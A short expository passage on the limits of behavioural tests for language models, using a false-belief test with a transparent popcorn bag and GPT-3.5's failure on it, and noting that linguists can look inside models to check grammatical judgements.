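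Methods based on behaviour don't always carry over from people to networks. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test of whether someone understands false beliefs. A person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and a child who understands beliefs will say that the person expects chocolate. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, and the language model GPT-3.5 still failed to recognise that this would change the person's belief. But others later found that many such mistakes disappeared when they spelled out what follows from the bag being transparent, so the models may have misunderstood transparency rather than beliefs. Linguists who treat a model's word probabilities as judgements of grammar could be misled in the same way, although they can look inside the model to check.
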